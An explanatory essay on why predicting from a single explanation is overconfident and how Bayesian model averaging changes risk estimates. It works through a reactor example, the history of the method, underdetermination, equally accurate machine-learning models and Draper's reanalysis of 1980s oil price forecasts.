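# Why predictions from a single explanation are overconfident, and how averaging over competing explanations changes the estimate of risk

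## Predicting from one explanation and predicting from several

Model uncertainty is doubt about which of several explanations is correct. An explanation here is a hypothesis, theory or statistical model that assigns probabilities both to the data already seen and to outcomes not yet seen. Often several explanations fit the same data but give different predictions for a new case. A forecaster can choose one explanation and predict as if it were true, or predict from all of them, weighting each by its probability. Statisticians call the second method Bayesian model averaging. The two methods can give very different estimates of the same risk.

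### A case with two explanations

Suppose that a chemical plant has run a reactor forty times at its usual temperature without trouble, and the manager now wants to run it hotter. Perhaps the reaction is stable at every temperature the reactor can reach. Or perhaps it is stable only up to a threshold slightly above the usual temperature, beyond which it may run away and burst the vessel. The stable explanation and the threshold explanation fit the forty runs equally well, because below the threshold they make the same predictions. For the hotter run they differ a great deal. The stable explanation gives a 0.1% chance of harm and the threshold explanation gives 50%. (The numbers are invented.)

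A manager who picks the stable explanation estimates the risk of an accident at one in a thousand and probably goes ahead, while one who picks the threshold explanation estimates it at one in two and does not. The forty runs don't favour either explanation, so the estimate depends on habit or on which explanation came to mind first.

The alternative is to keep both explanations and average their predictions. With equal weights, the average is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 50% = 25.05%, or about 25%. Statisticians also call this averaged prediction the posterior predictive. It is the marginal probability of harm, where "marginal" means that it does not assume either explanation is true. Neither explanation gives a risk of 25%, but the manager does not know which one is true, and 25% is the risk given the manager's evidence.

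### Prior, likelihood and posterior weight

The equal weights need a justification, and Bayes' rule supplies the procedure. Each explanation starts with a prior, the probability it has before anyone takes the data into account. The likelihood is the probability that the explanation gave to the data that in fact turned up. Multiplying the two, and dividing by the total over all the explanations so that the results sum to one, yields the posterior weight:

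posterior weight = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all explanations)

If both explanations start at 0.5, the forty quiet runs don't change their weights, because the runs were equally probable under both. Now suppose the plant's chemist heats a small sample past the suspected threshold and sees nothing unusual. Under the stable explanation, this result had a probability of 0.9, since contamination occasionally heats a sample anyway. Under the threshold explanation, it had a probability of 0.3, since a small sample loses heat quickly and a runaway can go unnoticed. Multiplying each starting weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which add up to 0.60. Dividing by this total gives posterior weights of 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75 for the stable explanation and 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25 for the threshold explanation.

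The stable explanation is now three times as likely as the other, and it still gives a 0.1% chance of harm. The averaged prediction is 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 50%, or about 12.6%. That is about half what it was before the test, but still more than a hundred times the prediction from the stable explanation alone.

Real models usually contain unknown quantities, such as the exact temperature of the threshold. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, writes the averaged prediction as an average first over the possible values of these quantities within each model, then over the models.

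The prior can matter as much as the data. One common rule favours simple explanations by halving the prior for every extra bit needed to write an explanation down. If the threshold explanation needed ten more bits than the stable one, its prior would be about a thousand times smaller, and the averaged prediction after the forty runs would be about 0.15% instead of 25%. So two explanations that fit the data equally well can deserve different weights. Steel warns that posterior weights are typically quite sensitive to prior assumptions, and that this sensitivity does not vanish as the sample grows.

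### Calibration, chance and doubt

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A single reactor gives little evidence of it, since the vessel either bursts or does not. Suppose instead that a thousand plants have the same forty quiet runs and the same plan, and that the stable explanation is true of 500 and the threshold explanation of the other 500. About 250 of the plants will have an accident. A forecaster who always relies on the stable explanation expects one accident, one who always relies on the threshold explanation expects 500, and one who averages the two expects 250. A forecaster who tosses a coin at each plant to choose an explanation is also poorly calibrated, because about 125 of the 500 or so plants that get the 0.1% forecast will have an accident.

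Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1, or intervals narrower, than the evidence supports. Here only the forecaster who relies on the stable explanation is overconfident. The one who relies on the threshold explanation gives a figure that is too high, but not too close to 1. If the threshold explanation had given a 99% chance of harm, both forecasters would have been overconfident. Averaging is calibrated for the thousand plants only because its weights match the proportions of plants for which each explanation is true. If the threshold explanation were true of just 100 plants, about 51 of the thousand would have accidents, and a forecaster using equal weights would overstate the risk fivefold.

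The 25% figure combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance within an explanation. Even if the manager knew that the threshold explanation was true, the outcome of the hotter run would still be a coin toss, decided by impurities and uneven mixing. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which explanation is true, and evidence can reduce it, as the chemist's test did. A more detailed explanation that included impurities would shift the boundary between the two, because the manager could then find out some of what had been left to chance.

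Whether the 25% comes from chance or from doubt between the explanations makes no difference to the risk of one run, but it makes a large difference over ten. Suppose that the plant repairs the vessel after any accident and continues the runs. If everyone knew that each run carried an independent 25% risk, the probability of ten runs without an accident would be about 6%. If the 25% comes from even doubt between the two explanations, that probability is about 50%, because the stable explanation may well be true and would then apply to all ten runs. A stronger vessel protects against accidents that happen by chance, but when the risk comes from doubt, a cheap test of the explanations may be the better purchase.

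### Origins of the idea

The advice to keep every explanation that fits is far older than the arithmetic for averaging over them. Around 300 BCE, the Greek philosopher Epicurus wrote in the *Letter to Pythocles* that anyone who accepts one explanation and rejects another "equally consistent with the phenomena" has abandoned the study of nature for myth. Later in the letter, he applies this to the face in the moon, which might come from a difference in the moon's parts or from something in front of it. According to Tsouna's *The Method of Multiple Explanations Revisited*, Aristotle had used the method before Epicurus to explain shooting stars, and Aristotle's successor Theophrastus had listed seven possible causes of thunder.

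Epicurus's version differs from the modern one in several ways. As Tsouna reads him, he applied it to the heavens, the weather and events such as earthquakes, but not to the fundamentals of atomic physics, where he wanted the single correct account. He kept many explanations partly out of ignorance, but also because he believed that such phenomena could really have several causes. His stated aim was peace of mind. Most importantly, his method tests only whether an explanation agrees with observation and assigns no weights, so an Epicurean at the chemical plant would keep both explanations and have no figure for the risk.

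The statistical work began with discomfort about how economists used their data. In *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, Leamer recalls watching economists at the University of Michigan in the late 1960s build a model of the economy in the basement, then teach a theory on the top floor that assumed the model was known before anyone saw the data. Leamer's book *Specification Searches* (1978) was about the model building that went on in the basement. After a long search through candidate models, the final model's standard errors lose their usual meaning. Steel finds model averaging already described in that book, but Leamer preferred sensitivity analysis. Because nobody can commit to one prior, Leamer developed tools that show how far the conclusions move when the prior changes.

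Leamer later joined four statisticians in a funding proposal to the US National Science Foundation, *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1987). They advocated a Bayesian treatment, which they hoped would help decision-makers judge how much to hedge. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, gave the problem its standard diagnosis. Analysts search the data for a single best structure, such as the shape of the relation between two quantities, and proceed as if they knew it to be correct. They usually allow for uncertainty about the numbers inside that structure but not about the structure itself, so their conclusions are often too confident. Draper, whose examples included oil prices and the space shuttle, noted that the Bayesian remedy had long been available in principle, but that advances in computing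 were only then making it routine. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, warned that ignoring model uncertainty leads to decisions "more risky than one thinks they are".

In AI safety, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in its proposal for Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. The paper considers two equally good explanations of the data, one of which predicts that an action is harmful. It argues that one should then "estimate the marginal probability of harm" rather than arbitrarily choose one explanation. It also warns that the usual training methods for neural networks reward a good fit, so when many explanations fit equally well, training does not penalize a network for settling on one of them. The network may then commit to an explanation without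 anyone having chosen it or knowing about it. A formal sequel, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), uses the probabilities obtained by averaging over explanations as the training target.

### Three separate claims

The argument for averaging joins three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

**Several explanations usually fit the data.** Rival explanations matter in practice only if they keep appreciable weight given the priors and the data, and make different predictions about the case at hand. A rival that takes ten more bits to describe and fits no better hardly changes the forecast, unless it predicts a harm so severe that even a very small probability of it matters.

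**Committing to one explanation can cause overconfidence, as the arithmetic in the reactor case shows.** How often this happens, and how large the error is, depends on real forecasts and forecasters. Steel says that inference from a single selected model can be systematically wrong as well as too precise. He also allows that selecting one explanation may be reasonable for someone who wants to know which is true and has good reason to think the true one is on the list. The manager, however, wants to know whether the vessel will burst, which doesn't require choosing an explanation.

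**Averaging gives a better basis for safety decisions.** This is the easiest of the three claims to dispute, because someone can accept the other two and still reject it. Leamer did something close to that, arguing that the weights depend on a prior nobody can specify precisely. Averaging also doesn't always improve prediction by much. In a comment on the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues, Draper re-examined its example of patients with liver disease, in which a better method should place more of those who go on to die in the high-risk group. The death rate in that group was 81% with averaging and 75% with a standard method of selecting one model, each uncertain by five or six percentage points. Draper thought the practical advantage was small, and suggested that gains shrink when there are many observations for each variable in the model.

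In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposed a stricter rule: an AI system should refuse an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. At the chemical plant with equal weights, the average and the stricter rule would both stop most managers. If further tests cut the weight of the threshold explanation to 1%, the averaged prediction would fall to about 0.6%, and some managers would accept that risk. Under the stricter rule, the decision would depend on whether an explanation with a weight of 1% still counts as plausible.

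## Why several explanations fit the same data

It is easy to prove mathematically that several explanations can fit the same data. Whether the rivals are plausible enough to keep any weight, and whether their predictions differ in any important way, are empirical questions that depend on the models and data.

### More models than data

Draper takes perhaps the simplest case, a series of yes-or-no outcomes. Ten reactor runs, each with or without trouble, would be an example. They can turn out in 2^10 = 1,024 different ways. In the most general sense, a model of the runs assigns a probability to each of these sequences. The probabilities must sum to one, so 1,023 of them are free to vary. The space of possible models therefore has 1,023 dimensions, and the analyst has ten observations to help choose a model from it.

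Analysts rarely notice this, because they begin with an assumption that rules out nearly all of the space. They usually assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same probability of trouble, p. The value of p then determines all 1,024 probabilities. For instance, a sequence with trouble only in the third run has probability p(1 − p)^9. If the assumption holds, ten runs without trouble are good evidence that p is small. But they are hardly evidence for the assumption itself, because they fit just as well with a deposit that is slowly building up on the vessel wall and will cause trouble around the fifteenth run.

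More data of the same kind will not settle the structure of the model, because each further run doubles the number of possible sequences of results. For the forty runs at the chemical plant, the space of possible models has about 1.1 trillion dimensions. Draper concludes that nobody can count on the data to "swamp the prior" when the structure is in question. He accepts that analysts have to rule out most of the space in advance, but advises them to start from a standard structure and widen it in the directions that the context or the data suggest, rather than keep only that structure.

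### Curves that part beyond the data

Suppose that an instrument reads 1, 2 and 3 at settings 1, 2 and 3. The line y = x passes through all three points. So does every curve of the form

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

because the added term is zero at each of the settings tried so far. At setting 4 the added term equals 6c. The line predicts a reading of 4 there, while the curve with c = 1 predicts 10 and the curve with c = −1 predicts −2. A fourth reading would leave only one value of c, but then a new term that is zero at all four settings would bring back an infinite family of curves.

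*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which several plausible explanations fit the same data. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is how fast infected people pass on the disease, and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early counts can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, the rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.4 and D = 10 and when β = 2.3 and D = 0.5. Yet in a city of a million people, the first pair leads to a peak of about 400,000 people infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 9,000.

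D'Amour and colleagues simulated such an epidemic and found pairs of values that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Their model had the right form, since they had used it to generate the data, but the early data held too little information to identify the right pair. The fitting procedure returned different pairs depending on where it began its search for D. Epidemiologists address this problem with outside evidence, such as measurements of the virus in patients and surveys of how often people meet. Models of the space shuttle's O-ring seals had the same problem. They gave similar predictions above 53°F but different ones at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger launched.

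### The same correlations from different causes

A few readings from the new region would distinguish two curves, but competing causal explanations may remain indistinguishable however much data of the same kind researchers collect.

Suppose a plant's records show a rough-running pump and high pressure together on 40% of days, neither on 40%, the rough pump alone on 10% and high pressure alone on 10%. (The figures are again invented.) One possible explanation is that the rough pump causes the high pressure. If the pump runs rough on half of all days, and the pressure is high with probability 0.8 on rough days and 0.2 on smooth ones, then both occur on 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of days, and the other three figures also match. Another possible explanation is that the high pressure makes the pump run rough. Swapping the two variables in the calculation gives the same four figures, so even a million more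 days of records would not favor either explanation.

Now the manager considers replacing the pump with one that always runs smoothly. If rough running causes the high pressure, the share of high-pressure days will fall from 50% to 20%. If high pressure causes the rough running, the share will stay at 50% and the money will have been wasted. Both explanations predict a 20% chance of high pressure on a day when the pump happens to run smoothly. Their predictions differ only when somebody makes it run smoothly, which researchers on causation call an intervention.

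A causal graph represents an explanation by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. Graphs that fit the same probabilities form a Markov equivalence class. Bengio points out that several causal models can remain consistent with even infinite observational data. Allowing for hidden causes adds to the ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games might make children aggressive, aggressive children might like such games, or bullying or neglect might lead to both.

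An experiment can distinguish between the explanations. The plant could fit a smooth-running pump on randomly chosen days and compare the pressure with the pressure on other days. That is easy with a pump, but when the intervention is itself dangerous, the manager needs a forecast before anyone tries it.

### Underdetermination

Philosophers call this situation the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described one version of it in the early twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended his argument from physics to all knowledge. Scientists can only test a hypothesis together with others, such as assumptions about their instruments, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, looked for another planet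 and found Neptune. They tried the same thing with Mercury, which also strayed from its predicted orbit, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. Einstein's new theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

The argument for averaging depends on the claim that one body of evidence may support several theories. Duhem pointed out that even decisively refuting the theory that light consists of particles would not prove that it consists of waves, because light might be something else.

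Some philosophers have held that every theory has a rival that matches it on all possible evidence. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin disputed this in 1991. They argued that new instruments change what people can observe, and that theories yield predictions only with background assumptions that also change, so two theories that fit the evidence equally well now may not do so later. They added that two theories can make the same predictions and still deserve different degrees of belief, for instance if one follows from a broader theory with independent support. A common reply is that the current theory might always have some rival that fits the available evidence equally well, even if it is a different rival each time.

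Critics also object that many of the proposed rivals are contrived. A standard recipe is to take any theory and claim that it is true only when someone is looking. The philosopher Kyle Stanford compares such rivals to Descartes's demon, who might be faking all our experience. He argues that they threaten every belief equally, and so give no special reason to doubt a scientific theory. Philip Kitcher wants to see an actual rival before lowering his confidence in a theory.

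Much of this dispute doesn't matter for forecasting. If two theories make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe, they make the same prediction about whether the vessel will burst, and the manager can use either. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, so no estimate of risk depends on which is true. Most contrived rivals can be given a low prior, so that they have little effect on the forecast. Laudan and Leplin's point about unequal support is, in effect, a point about priors.

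That leaves what the philosopher Lawrence Sklar called transient underdetermination, in which theories make different predictions but the evidence so far supports them about equally. Later evidence may settle the question, but people often have to decide before it arrives. At the chemical plant, the hotter run itself would best distinguish the explanations, but the manager can't observe it without taking the risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly been in this position, often without knowing it because nobody had yet thought of the rival theory.

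### Equally accurate models

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, used the term Rashomon Effect for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from the Japanese film in which witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident. In Breiman's simplest example, an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations with no variable in common, so each would give a different account of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, and it settled into 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

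A "Rashomon set" usually means every model of a given kind whose average error is within some tolerance ε of the best model's. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses this definition. Noise in the world makes these sets larger, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025).

However, models with nearly equal accuracy do not always have nearly equal posterior weights. In an ordinary regression with normally distributed errors, the ratio of two models' best likelihoods is the ratio of their squared errors raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of cases. A 1% difference in squared error favours the better model by only 1.6 to 1 with 100 cases, but by about 145 to 1 with 1,000. A tolerance that sounds strict can therefore include models that a large dataset has made improbable.

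Breiman's equations also differ mainly in which variables they use, and equations with different variables may still make similar predictions. D'Amour and colleagues tested predictions directly by training 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, the classifiers were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted which classifiers would do best on the pixelated ones. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

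The same pattern appeared in medical models. Ten classifiers that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina differed more from one another on images from a camera type absent from their training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had almost the same calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement between models without changing the kind of data. They trained 1,500 models on medical images such as CT scans, X-rays and blood cell images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In their main experiments, a statistical test could not distinguish any model from the most accurate one in its group, with two exceptions. The models may still not have been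 equally good, because measured accuracy in one group differed by up to 16% and a larger test set might have exposed real differences. But a hospital choosing among them would have had no better evidence, and models that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Analysts' choices about which records to drop, how to define the outcome and what to adjust for can matter as much as random seeds. To measure the effect, researchers have given the same data and question to many teams. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts one of the best-known cases, in which Silberzahn and colleagues had 29 teams analyse the same soccer records to see whether referees sent off players with darker skin more often. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. A split like this can exaggerate the disagreement,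 because two teams with almost the same estimate may fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data from many countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the question combined several hypotheses. The data contained six measures of support, covering areas from pensions to housing, and more than one measure of immigration, so two teams could differ without contradicting each other. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had meant to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable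 for testing it.

Engzell's objection is a good one, and later studies show how far it applies. Bertran and colleagues used AI systems as the analysts and told them all to estimate the same precisely defined quantity. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the 4,946 analyses as unsound. Among those that passed, estimates of how watching television news relates to the consistency of people's political views still ranged from negative to positive, so a vague question cannot be the whole explanation. However, some prompts told the analysts to look for results that supported the hypothesis, which probably widened the spread.

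In another experiment with AI analysts, nearly all the disagreement came from the vagueness of the question. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents estimate yearly trends in a decade of trading in one investment fund. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and 95% of the variance came from whether an agent had counted dollars or shares. Among agents that had made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most a quarter of a point. Because dollar volume and share volume are different quantities, these agents could all have been right.

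Organisers may also pick topics on which they expect analysts to disagree. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, reduced this problem by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts re-examined one claim from each study, producing 504 reanalyses. Only 34% of the results were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size, but 74% of the analysts reached the same conclusion as the original study. Another 24% found no effect or could not tell, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Reasonable analyses may vary more than these results show, because five analysts cannot try every reasonable approach, and all the analysts had seen the published study, which may have influenced them.

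### When the disagreement matters

Nearly all of those 504 reanalyses agree on whether the effect runs in the opposite direction, but they agree less on its size. Most of the estimates differ from the original by more than the narrow tolerance, so someone deciding whether the effect is large enough to justify a costly programme will get different answers from different reanalyses.

Competing explanations matter to a forecast only if they give different predictions for the event in question. In the pump example, the two causal explanations give the same forecast of tomorrow's pressure from today's records but different forecasts of what a new pump would do. Which explanation is true therefore matters to the manager who wants to know what a new pump would do, but not to an insurer who only wants to forecast tomorrow's pressure.

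Models that fit the same data can agree on some cases and disagree on others. Lockfisch and colleagues compared groups of 50 models on medical images. The share of images without a unanimous prediction ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood-cell models to 50% for one group of breast-ultrasound models, and the disagreement was concentrated on particular images. For most blood-cell images, it made no difference which model a hospital used, but the diagnosis for some ultrasound images depended on a random seed. More accurate models tended to disagree less. A larger network raised average accuracy on the ultrasound images from 84.7% to 89.1% and increased the share with a unanimous prediction by 12.8 percentage points.

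But unanimous predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. On some images all 50 models gave the same wrong diagnosis, which is unsurprising since they had the same design and training data. Similarly, the two explanations of the reactor agree about another run at the usual temperature. They would still agree about that after four hundred quiet runs, but their forecasts for the hotter run would still be 0.1% and 50%.

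## How committing to one explanation makes predictions overconfident

When explanations disagree about a new case, a forecaster has two reasons for doubt. Each explanation leaves something to chance, and any of them may be false. A forecaster who commits to one explanation allows only for chance, so the prediction is overconfident. Many forecasters also choose their explanation because it fits the data well, and choosing this way makes the fit look better than it is. Ignoring the other explanations and overrating the fit often occur together, but correcting one error does not correct the other.

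### The two parts of the variance

The variance of a prediction is the average squared distance between the outcome and its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Suppose that explanation i has posterior weight wᵢ and predicts an outcome with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The averaged prediction then has the mean μ = Σwᵢμᵢ. If explanation i is true, the outcome differs from μ by the sum of two amounts: its chance distance from μᵢ, and the fixed gap μᵢ − μ. Squaring this sum also produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the chance distances cancel out. The average squared distance from μ is therefore σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ)². Weighting this by wᵢ and adding up over all the explanations gives

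total variance = Σwᵢσᵢ² + Σwᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the average variance within explanations, and the second is the variance between them. Statisticians call this result the law of total variance. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, point out that the second sum is zero only when one explanation has all the weight or every explanation with any weight predicts the same mean. A forecaster who commits to one explanation assumes it has all the weight, whatever the evidence supports.

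The line and the curve from the previous section pass through the same three readings, but at setting 4 the line predicts a reading of 4 and the curve with c = 1 predicts 10. If they have equal weights, and readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, the averaged prediction has a mean of 7. The variance within explanations is 1, and the variance between them is 0.5 × 3² + 0.5 × 3² = 9. The total is 10, so the standard deviation is about 3.2. A forecaster who commits to the line leaves out the variance between explanations and reports a variance of 1.

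That forecaster's 90% interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.6. It contains the reading 90% of the time if the line is true but almost never if the curve is true, so its real success rate is about 45%. The averaged prediction has a 90% interval from about 2.7 to 11.3. Its mean is a poor guess at the reading, which has only about a 2% chance of falling between 6 and 8. It is safer to calculate the interval from the mixture itself than to assume a bell curve, because variance does not describe a prediction's shape. *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression* (2026) does this with data that include readings from buildings' meters.

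*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) works out the formula for a yes-or-no event. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the probability alone determines the total variance. At the chemical plant with equal weights, the averaged risk of about 25% gives a total variance of about 0.19. About two-thirds comes from chance within the explanations and one-third from the disagreement between them. Committing to one explanation changes the probability itself, to 0.1% or 50%, rather than narrowing an interval, because a yes-or-no prediction has no interval to narrow.

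The first part of the variance corresponds to aleatory uncertainty and the second to epistemic uncertainty, labels that *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) applies in Earth science. Uncertainty about a number within an explanation, such as the reactor's exact threshold temperature, can go into either part, depending on what the forecaster counts as a separate explanation. Dustin and Clarke stress that the total variance stays the same however one divides it.

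If the weights are right and the true explanation is on the list, committing to one explanation understates the variance by exactly the formula's second term, on average over the explanations. Whether adding this variance improves calibration in practice is an empirical question, as *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression* acknowledges.

Physicists' measurements of the speed of light suggest that committing to one explanation often makes predictions overconfident. According to Draper, about every twenty years physicists accepted a new value that was inconsistent with their earlier error bands. They had calculated those bands as if experiments suffered only from random error. Assuming that each experiment may also have its own bias produces wider, better calibrated bands.

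In the printed discussion of Draper's paper, the statistician David Spiegelhalter gave a stranger example. A regional health authority had used a fitted straight line to project the 1995 rate of gonorrhoea at about −12 cases per 100,000 people, with a range from −28 to 3. Spiegelhalter conceded that the calculations might have been flawless, given the straight line.

### Choosing and testing with the same data

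Suppose an analyst has 20 candidate variables, all unrelated to the outcome. To test one, the analyst computes a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least as good as the one observed. For an unrelated variable picked in advance, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. But if the analyst tests all 20 and reports the best one, the reported p-value is the smallest of the 20. If the variables are independent, it averages 1/21, or just under 0.05. It is this low because the analyst used the same data to pick the variable and to test it, without correcting for the selection.

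Real searches involve more choices than this. In 1991 the statistician J. L. Adams published a simulation of such searches, which Draper describes as perhaps the most comprehensive up to that time. Adams generated datasets with 10 to 70 cases, 5 to 30 candidate variables and an outcome that was pure noise. Adams then analysed them with 114 regression strategies, which differed in whether they discarded outliers, selected variables automatically, transformed the variables or transformed the outcome.

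Correctly calibrated p-values for the fit of the final model would have averaged 0.5. Every automatic variable-selection strategy produced an average below 0.01, and the most opportunistic strategies produced averages well below 0.001. Draper found it troubling that some of the worst strategies closely resembled standard textbook advice.

Pure noise is an extreme case. In the discussion, John Pratt of Harvard expected less damage in the usual situation, where some variables matter. Andrew Grieve, a statistician at a drug company, predicted that many colleagues would call the strategies a parody of how they work, but he considered the strategies typical of what textbooks recommend.

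Selection also makes forecasts overconfident by inflating R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model accounts for. Inflated R² is the first item in the statistician Frank Harrell's list of what goes wrong when the data are used to choose the variables (reproduced by freerangestats.info, 2024). In a regression, the variance of a new prediction is roughly 1 − R² times the variance of the outcome, so selection shrinks the first term of the variance formula, in addition to the second term that commitment removes. If a search through noise produces an R² of 0.5 when the true figure is zero, the forecaster will report a standard deviation about 30% too small, and the 90% intervals will contain the outcome at most about three times in four.

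Fresh data can correct the first of these errors but not the second. If the analyst sets aside part of the data and uses it only to test the chosen explanation, the test will give a fair measure of how well the explanation fits cases of the same kind. At the chemical plant, however, those cases would only be more quiet runs, which cannot establish the risk of the hotter one. Draper adds that a small dataset may have too few cases to both choose an explanation and test it, and that doubt about the explanation is greatest when data are few.

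Benedikt Pötscher of the University of Vienna objected that the mistake is calculating as if the model had been chosen before seeing the data, not choosing a single best model. He said an analyst can correct for the search for a model. Draper agreed in principle, but replied that nobody had yet described what analysts do in realistic problems precisely enough to work out the correction.

### The oil price in 1986

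In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices from 1981 to 2020. They ran ten leading economic models under twelve scenarios, or sets of assumptions. The forum's *EMF 6 World Oil* (1982) lists a reference scenario and eleven others, including low economic growth and a disruption of supply. The group called the reference scenario a plausible median case and warned readers not to treat its projections as a forecast. But the final report concentrated on that scenario and concluded that most of the uncertainty was about how fast prices would rise.

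Under the reference scenario, the ten models predicted an average price of about $39 a barrel for 1986, and the spread among them implied a 90% band from $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Other institutions were making similar forecasts, and by one estimate governments and companies invested $500 billion based on them. Draper takes this figure from J. Syme's RAND study *Forecast Models and Policy Analysis*, which examined how the models' assumptions had made the forecasts so inaccurate.

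The band averaged over ten models, but the people who used it committed to a single scenario and in effect gave the other eleven no weight. They also left out the error that any of the models could make even if that scenario came true.

Draper recalculated the forecast to correct both omissions. He gave the reference scenario a weight of 32% and the others 4% or 8%, mostly according to how many unusual conditions each required. He weighted the ten models equally within each scenario. The group had not estimated the models' own errors, so Draper tried several error sizes. In the version he reports in detail, the standard deviation of the error is a quarter of the model's forecast.

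| Scenario | Average forecast for 1986 | Standard deviation across the ten models | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | $39 | $8 | 32% |
| Oil demand reduction | $33 | $8 | 8% |
| Low demand elasticity (demand responds little to price) | $54 | $22 | 8% |
| Demand reduction and low elasticity | $42 | $16 | 4% |
| Low economic growth | $34 | $7 | 8% |
| Slow growth of alternative energy | $41 | $9 | 8% |
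| Drop in OPEC production | $82 | $44 | 4% |
| Technological breakthrough | $38 | $7 | 8% |
| Drop in OPEC production and low elasticity | $121 | $67 | 4% |
| Optimistic | $29 | $5 | 4% |
| Drop in OPEC production and demand reduction | $48 | $11 | 4% |
| High oil price | $59 | $12 | 8% |

The new distribution had a mean of about $46 and a standard deviation of about $30, compared with $8 for the models under the reference scenario alone. Its 90% interval ran from $20 to $92. Applying the variance formula twice, first to the scenarios and then to the models within each scenario, divides the total into three parts:

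895 = 354 (between scenarios) + 363 (between models within a scenario) + 178 (prediction error within a model)

About 40% of the variance therefore came from uncertainty about the scenario, 40% from uncertainty about the model and 20% from the models' own errors. The original band included only the disagreement between models under the reference scenario. That disagreement had a variance of about 64, compared with a weighted average of 363 over all twelve scenarios.

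Even after averaging, a price of $13 remained unlikely, with only about 1% of the distribution below $14. Draper says that $13 was "by no means out of the question" and puts it only 1.1 standard deviations below the mean, but that figure understates how unlikely the price was because the distribution had a long upper tail. Averaging still gave such a low price a considerably higher probability than a bell curve with a mean of $39 and a standard deviation of $8, which would have put it well below one in a thousand.

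Much of the extra width was also in the wrong direction, toward higher prices. The scenario that combined a drop in OPEC production with low demand elasticity predicted $121 and, based on the figures in the table, accounts for about half of the total variance, despite its weight of only 4%. The optimistic scenario was the closest to what happened, but the models' predictions under it averaged $29 and differed little from one another. A forecaster who had known to choose that scenario would still have set the price far too high.

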